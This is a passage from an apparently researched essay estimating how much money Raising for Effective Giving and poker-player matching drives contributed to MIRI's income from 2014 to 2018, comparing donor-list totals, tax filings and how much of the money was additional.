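REG's total was the same on the list that MIRI published in November 2021. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018), which a programmer posted in July 2018, includes a table of donors and the charities they had supported, and REG's total is the same there too. MIRI has therefore added nothing to REG's total since mid-2018, so the total can't include any of the December 2018 match. The table includes a large gift that MIRI received in December 2017, so MIRI had probably had time to record the December 2017 match as well.

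Smith, the Crowley brothers and Merchak do not appear on the list either. MIRI says that its totals include "matching funds leveraged", which suggests that it credited the match to the donors who triggered it. If so, a supporter who gave $1,000 in December 2017 would be listed with $2,000. This is only an inference, because MIRI lists only donors who wish to be recognised, and the sponsors may not have wanted to be named.

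The list also seems to omit some of the money REG sent. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports at least $137,023 from REG and from regranting by REG's parent, EAF. MIRI's review of 2016 (2017) reports another $93,548 directly through REG. Together these come to $230,571, about $26,000 more than the list shows for all years. Perhaps MIRI recorded some of the 2015 money under EAF's name, or under the names of donors who had used REG's website.

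Once the $93,548 from 2016 is also subtracted, PokerStars' 2017 gift can account for at most about $58,000 of REG's total, down from $151,000. This limit assumes that the list is complete and that PokerStars didn't pay MIRI directly.

The reviews also show that REG's support grew quickly after the first $53,000, with about $84,000 more by the end of 2015. Much of this probably came from a matching drive that a poker player known as Ferruell had started among Russian poker players. When donations slowed, Boeree advertised the drive on Twitter, and MIRI (2015) told its supporters that Ferruell would match gifts to MIRI made through REG's website. Ferruell agreed to match up to $50,000, and roughly $30,000 had already come in. If that was the total before Ferruell's match, the drive had raised about $60,000 with it. Since these gifts went through REG, they should already be in the 2015 figure,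 and adding them to the wide count would risk counting them twice.

### MIRI's income year by year

The yearly totals below come from MIRI's tax filings, as published in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. They differ from MIRI's own figures by no more than about $7,500 in any year. For 2014, MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives a total one dollar higher.

In January 2016 MIRI estimated its 2015 income at about $1.3 million, but it revised this to $1,584,109 in a later review. The two fundraising drives of 2015 therefore brought in about 61% of its income that year, rather than the three quarters implied by the January estimate.

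| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Sent through REG | December match | REG's share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $0 | | 0% |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $137,023 | | 8.6% |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $93,548 | | 4.1% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | | $300,000 | 5.1% |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | | $229,000 | 4.1% |
| Total | $16,464,297 | $230,571 | $529,000 | 4.6% |

The zero for 2014 comes from REG's reports. The "Sent through REG" column is blank for 2017 and 2018 because MIRI has published no figure for either year. The narrow count can't be split by year because MIRI's list has no dates.

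The five-year shares depend on which money counts as REG's:

| What is counted | Amount | Share of five-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | $204,167 | 1.2% |
| Wide count | $733,167 | 4.5% |
| Both matches, plus MIRI's fuller estimates for 2015 and 2016 | about $879,000 | 5.3% |
| The same, plus all of PokerStars' 2017 gift | about $1,109,000 | 6.7% |

The wide count is the sum of $204,167, $300,000 and $229,000. Using the value MIRI recorded for the 2017 match, $295,899, would lower the wide count's share of MIRI's income only from 4.5% to 4.4%. The history of REG's total on the list makes double counting unlikely.

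MIRI gave fuller estimates in footnotes to its annual reviews. For 2015, it estimated that REG's support was closer to $200,000, counting gifts that donors made directly to MIRI on REG's advice. For 2016, it estimated REG and EAF's combined support at nearly $150,000, including gifts made through EAF, "many made on REG's advice". Some of that money may have had little to do with poker. The figure in the last row is certainly too high, because MIRI received only part of PokerStars' $230,000.

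REG mattered most to MIRI in 2015, when it supplied 8.6% of the year's contributions, or about 13% by the fuller estimate. Contributions grew by 28% that year even though Peter Thiel, until then a major donor, had stopped giving. The money from REG and EAF equaled about 40% of the increase. MIRI also named REG among the main reasons for its 44% growth in 2016, although REG's reported contribution had fallen by about a third.

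### The December fundraisers

The poker players look much more important in MIRI's December fundraisers. The $300,000 match made up 12% of the $2,504,625 MIRI raised in 2017, and the $229,000 match made up 24% of the $951,817 it raised in 2018.

These percentages overstate REG's share of the year's income because each fundraiser lasted only about a month and most of MIRI's money came at other times. The 2017 fundraiser brought in 43% of that year's contributions, so the match, at 12% of the fundraiser, was about 5% of the year's contributions. Outside the fundraiser, an anonymous donor gave MIRI $1.01 million in Ethereum in May, and Open Philanthropy paid it $1.25 million in October. The 2018 fundraiser brought in 17% of that year's contributions, so REG's 24% of the fundraiser was about 4% of the year's contributions.

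The match's share of the fundraiser therefore doubled, while its share of MIRI's income for the year fell slightly. The fundraiser had shrunk by more than half, but MIRI's yearly income had barely changed, partly because an anonymous Ethereum investor, whom MIRI now lists first among its largest contributors, gave in 2018.

### How much of it was additional money

MIRI would have received some of this money without REG. Only the rest is additional money, and no record separates the two.

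Most of the donors whose gifts the sponsors matched would probably have given to MIRI anyway. MIRI ran no winter fundraiser in 2016, yet it received about $430,000 that December, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it did run one. MIRI also calculated that its donor retention from 2015 to 2016, measured in dollars, was 89%, compared with an average of 46% for American charities.

Many of these supporters were also good at finding matching funds. In November 2018, MIRI was one of 18 charities in an Ethereum campaign run by the company WeTrust, which gave extra weight to the number of donors. According to MIRI, some supporters worked hard to figure out the exact matching formula, and MIRI won over 91% of the matching funds. Such donors have usually already chosen their charity and are looking for the best way to give. One commenter on MIRI's 2015 fundraiser gave $200 through REG's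 website and counted it as $400, thanks to Ferruell's match. That donor was already reading an appeal from MIRI, so probably only Ferruell's $200 was additional.

The wide count therefore rightly leaves out the matched donors' own gifts. Including them would add $529,000 and raise the share to 7.7%, but it would credit REG with money that MIRI would mostly have received anyway. The match may have persuaded a few people to give more, or to choose MIRI over another charity.

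The sponsors' money is more likely to have been additional. There is no sign that Smith or the Crowleys gave to MIRI outside the drives, and MIRI does not seem to have benefited from the drive after 2018. If MIRI had not been eligible in 2017, most of its $300,000 would presumably have gone to the other nine charities. It is less clear whether Merchak's money was additional, because he specifically backed MIRI's pool in 2018 and might have given to MIRI in some other way.

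But REG was not necessarily responsible for the money that was additional for MIRI. Smith had started the drives himself and might well have included MIRI without REG's help. EAF believed that REG had introduced the sponsors to effective altruism, which would make REG responsible for much more than the administration. This belief is plausible, but EAF had an obvious interest in holding it.

The gifts sent through REG in 2015 and 2016 are more likely to have been additional. Russian poker players would probably not have given to a mathematics institute in Berkeley without REG, and MIRI counted REG among its new funders in 2015. MIRI's estimate of nearly $200,000 for that year also implies that it credited REG's advice with about $63,000 in direct gifts. MIRI was well placed to judge this, although it had reason to be generous to an organisation that was sending it donors. Dickens valued REG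 as a way to multiply donations to MIRI, an argument that works only if most of the money was additional.

If three quarters of the $350,000 in MIRI's fuller estimates for 2015 and 2016, and half of the $529,000 in matching money, was additional and due to REG, then REG added about $527,000 to MIRI's income, or 3.2% of the five-year total. This is a rough guess, because both fractions are invented. If Smith would have run the same drives without REG, the second fraction should be near zero, and REG's share would fall to about 1.6%.

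### REG and MIRI's largest funders

REG was briefly one of MIRI's more important funders. Of the new funders MIRI singled out in 2015, only an anonymous donor ($219,000) and the Future of Life Institute ($166,943) gave more. In 2016, REG ranked behind Open Philanthropy ($500,000) and Blake Borgeson ($300,000), a biologist who later joined MIRI's board.

By 2017 other donors were giving MIRI much more. The poker players' bitcoin was the fifth-largest contribution in MIRI's review of that year, behind Open Philanthropy and three cryptocurrency donors. The largest of these gave more than three times as much as the poker players.

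The next table compares the all-time totals in riceissa's July 2018 data with those on MIRI's April 2026 list. A blank means the source has no figure.

| Funder | July 2018 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $802,136 | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $604,500 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |
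| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $200,000 | $1,101,000 |
| REG | $204,167 | $204,167 |

In the 2018 data, ten donors had given MIRI more than REG had. The true number was at least 13, because the data leave out Open Philanthropy, the anonymous Ethereum donor of 2017 and nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's grants. By 2026, 15 named donors had given more than REG, and Open Philanthropy had given 78 times as much. MIRI has moved REG to its list of past contributors, which covers donors who have given less than $500 in the past five years.

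REG ranks higher by the wide count, which would place it tenth among the named donors on the 2026 list. Its total would also exceed the $500,000 minimum for MIRI's separate list of largest contributors, where REG does not appear. The comparison slightly favors REG, since some of the matching money may already be included in other donors' totals.

MIRI has recently received much larger gifts. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz's gift is almost 14 times REG's wide count. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, brought in $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that was more than twice REG's wide count.

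MIRI has received much less in some other years. In 2024 it received only $595,907 in contributions, according to ProPublica, which is less than the $733,167 in the wide count. It spent $6.5 million that year, mostly from its reserves.
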